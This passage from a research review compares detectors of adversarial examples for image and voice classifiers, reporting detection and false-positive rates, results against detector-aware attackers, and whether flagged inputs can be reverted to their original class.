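Other detectors balance detection and false positives differently. On ViT-B/16, A²D caught between 89.5% and 93.1% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 11.2% at every radius. D_lc did better on both measures up to a radius of 0.3, but at 1.0 it rejected more than twice as many clean images as A²D. On the ordinary VGG16 at a radius of 0.5, ContraNet caught 85% of attacks with a false positive rate of 9%. ContraNet generates an image for the predicted class and compares it with the input, so it uses information about what genuine images look like, which isn't available to a detector that only checks whether another class is nearby.

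U-CAN, which Mizrahi and colleagues published in 2025, attaches small trained networks to a classifier's intermediate layers and flags inputs with unusual features. It could distinguish images with identical logits, which no test of the output alone can do. But it requires extra training, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it offers no formal guarantee. They did not test it alongside their own detectors, so their results don't show which approach detects more attacks at the same false positive rate.

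### Attackers who know about the detector

*The Odds are Odd* also tests its detector against an attacker who expects the detector's noise. On the WideResNet, the true positive rate fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 4.5%. Roth and colleagues considered the remaining detection rate remarkably high against an informed attacker. They had also tried attacking the statistical test directly, which was less effective.

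*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that other researchers later exposed flaws in the test with an objective designed for it. The failed assumption was that a test built for certain adversarial examples would work for all of them. Examples from common attacks tend to show the noise response, but an attacker who knows about it can look for examples that don't. A detector's designers may also fail to find the attack that breaks it.

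Zhao and colleagues dismissed attacks that directly increase the number of steps as infeasible, because the step count has no gradient to follow. The lack of a gradient is weak protection, since the attack that removed most of Hedge Defense's gains overcame a similar obstacle with an approximate gradient. Zhao and colleagues instead tested an attacker who raises the confidence parameter κ. On MNIST, A²D caught every example up to κ = 15 and missed about 3% at κ = 20, where the changes were much larger. Combining A²D with a detector for large changes stopped all of these attacks.

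For the undercover attack, Zhou and colleagues report that only 2.10% of attacks succeeded when the attacker knew about the detector.

Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who seeks the largest possible margin for the wrong class within the radius. On CIFAR-10, no attack fooled the classifier and also passed either detector. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% of attempts did both against D_Adv and 0.9% against D_lc. The CIFAR-10 result is less impressive at a radius of 0.5 because nearly all clean images fail the test there too.

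The attack follows from the lemma, which limits the margin, but D_Adv depends on whether its counterattack changes the label. A large margin makes the label harder to change only indirectly, so the test may underestimate what a better-informed attacker could do.

The certified share fell much more than the detection rate. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.1, D_Adv certified 76.4% of BIM examples but only 9.0% of examples from the informed attacker. If the Lipschitz constant is known, the guarantee is independent of the attack, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, but with a local estimate the attack strongly affects how many examples the guarantee covers. Using the largest of several estimates raised the share to 98.0%, but required more computation and produced slightly more false positives.

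### Detection without a label

Zhang and colleagues' detectors and A²D don't try to recover the labels of the inputs they flag, so their high detection rates are not evidence that a defender could have named the original class. These studies also compare attacked inputs with clean ones, without separating the attacked inputs that could be reverted from those that couldn't, so they don't show that the score predicts reversal.

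Worzyk and colleagues tested both detection and reversal on voice commands. A decision tree detected 99.9% of adversarial recordings and correctly recognised 99.8% of clean ones. When they trained another decision tree to recover the original word from ten possibilities, it succeeded on only 33.6% of adversarial recordings. A nearest-neighbour classifier recovered 67.6%, although it was worse at detection.

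*The Odds are Odd* is an exception because its score also identifies a class. The simplest version picks the class whose logit rises most under noise, relative to its threshold. A more complex version, trained on attacked images, reached 92.7% accuracy on PGD images with the WideResNet, compared with 96.0% on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 56.0% against the informed attacker. The success on PGD images comes from comparing how each class responds to noise, which the original softmax gap does not measure.

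D_Adv partly tests whether adversarial examples can be reverted. It flags an input only when its counterattack removes the wrong class's lead, so its true positive rate is also the share of adversarial images that the counterattack moved to the boundary or beyond. On the ordinary VGG16, that share was 100% for BIM examples at every radius in the main results, and also 100% for the informed attacker's examples, which had larger margins. On ImageNet with ResNet-50 at a radius of 0.1, it was 99.5% for BIM examples and 87.4% for the informed attacker's examples. Larger margins may therefore make a counterattack fail more often on some networks without making a visible difference on others.

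The measurements do not include the class in which each counterattack ended. Recording it, along with the softmax gap and logit margin before the counterattack, would show how many of these images returned to their original class and whether the gap or the margin predicted which ones did.
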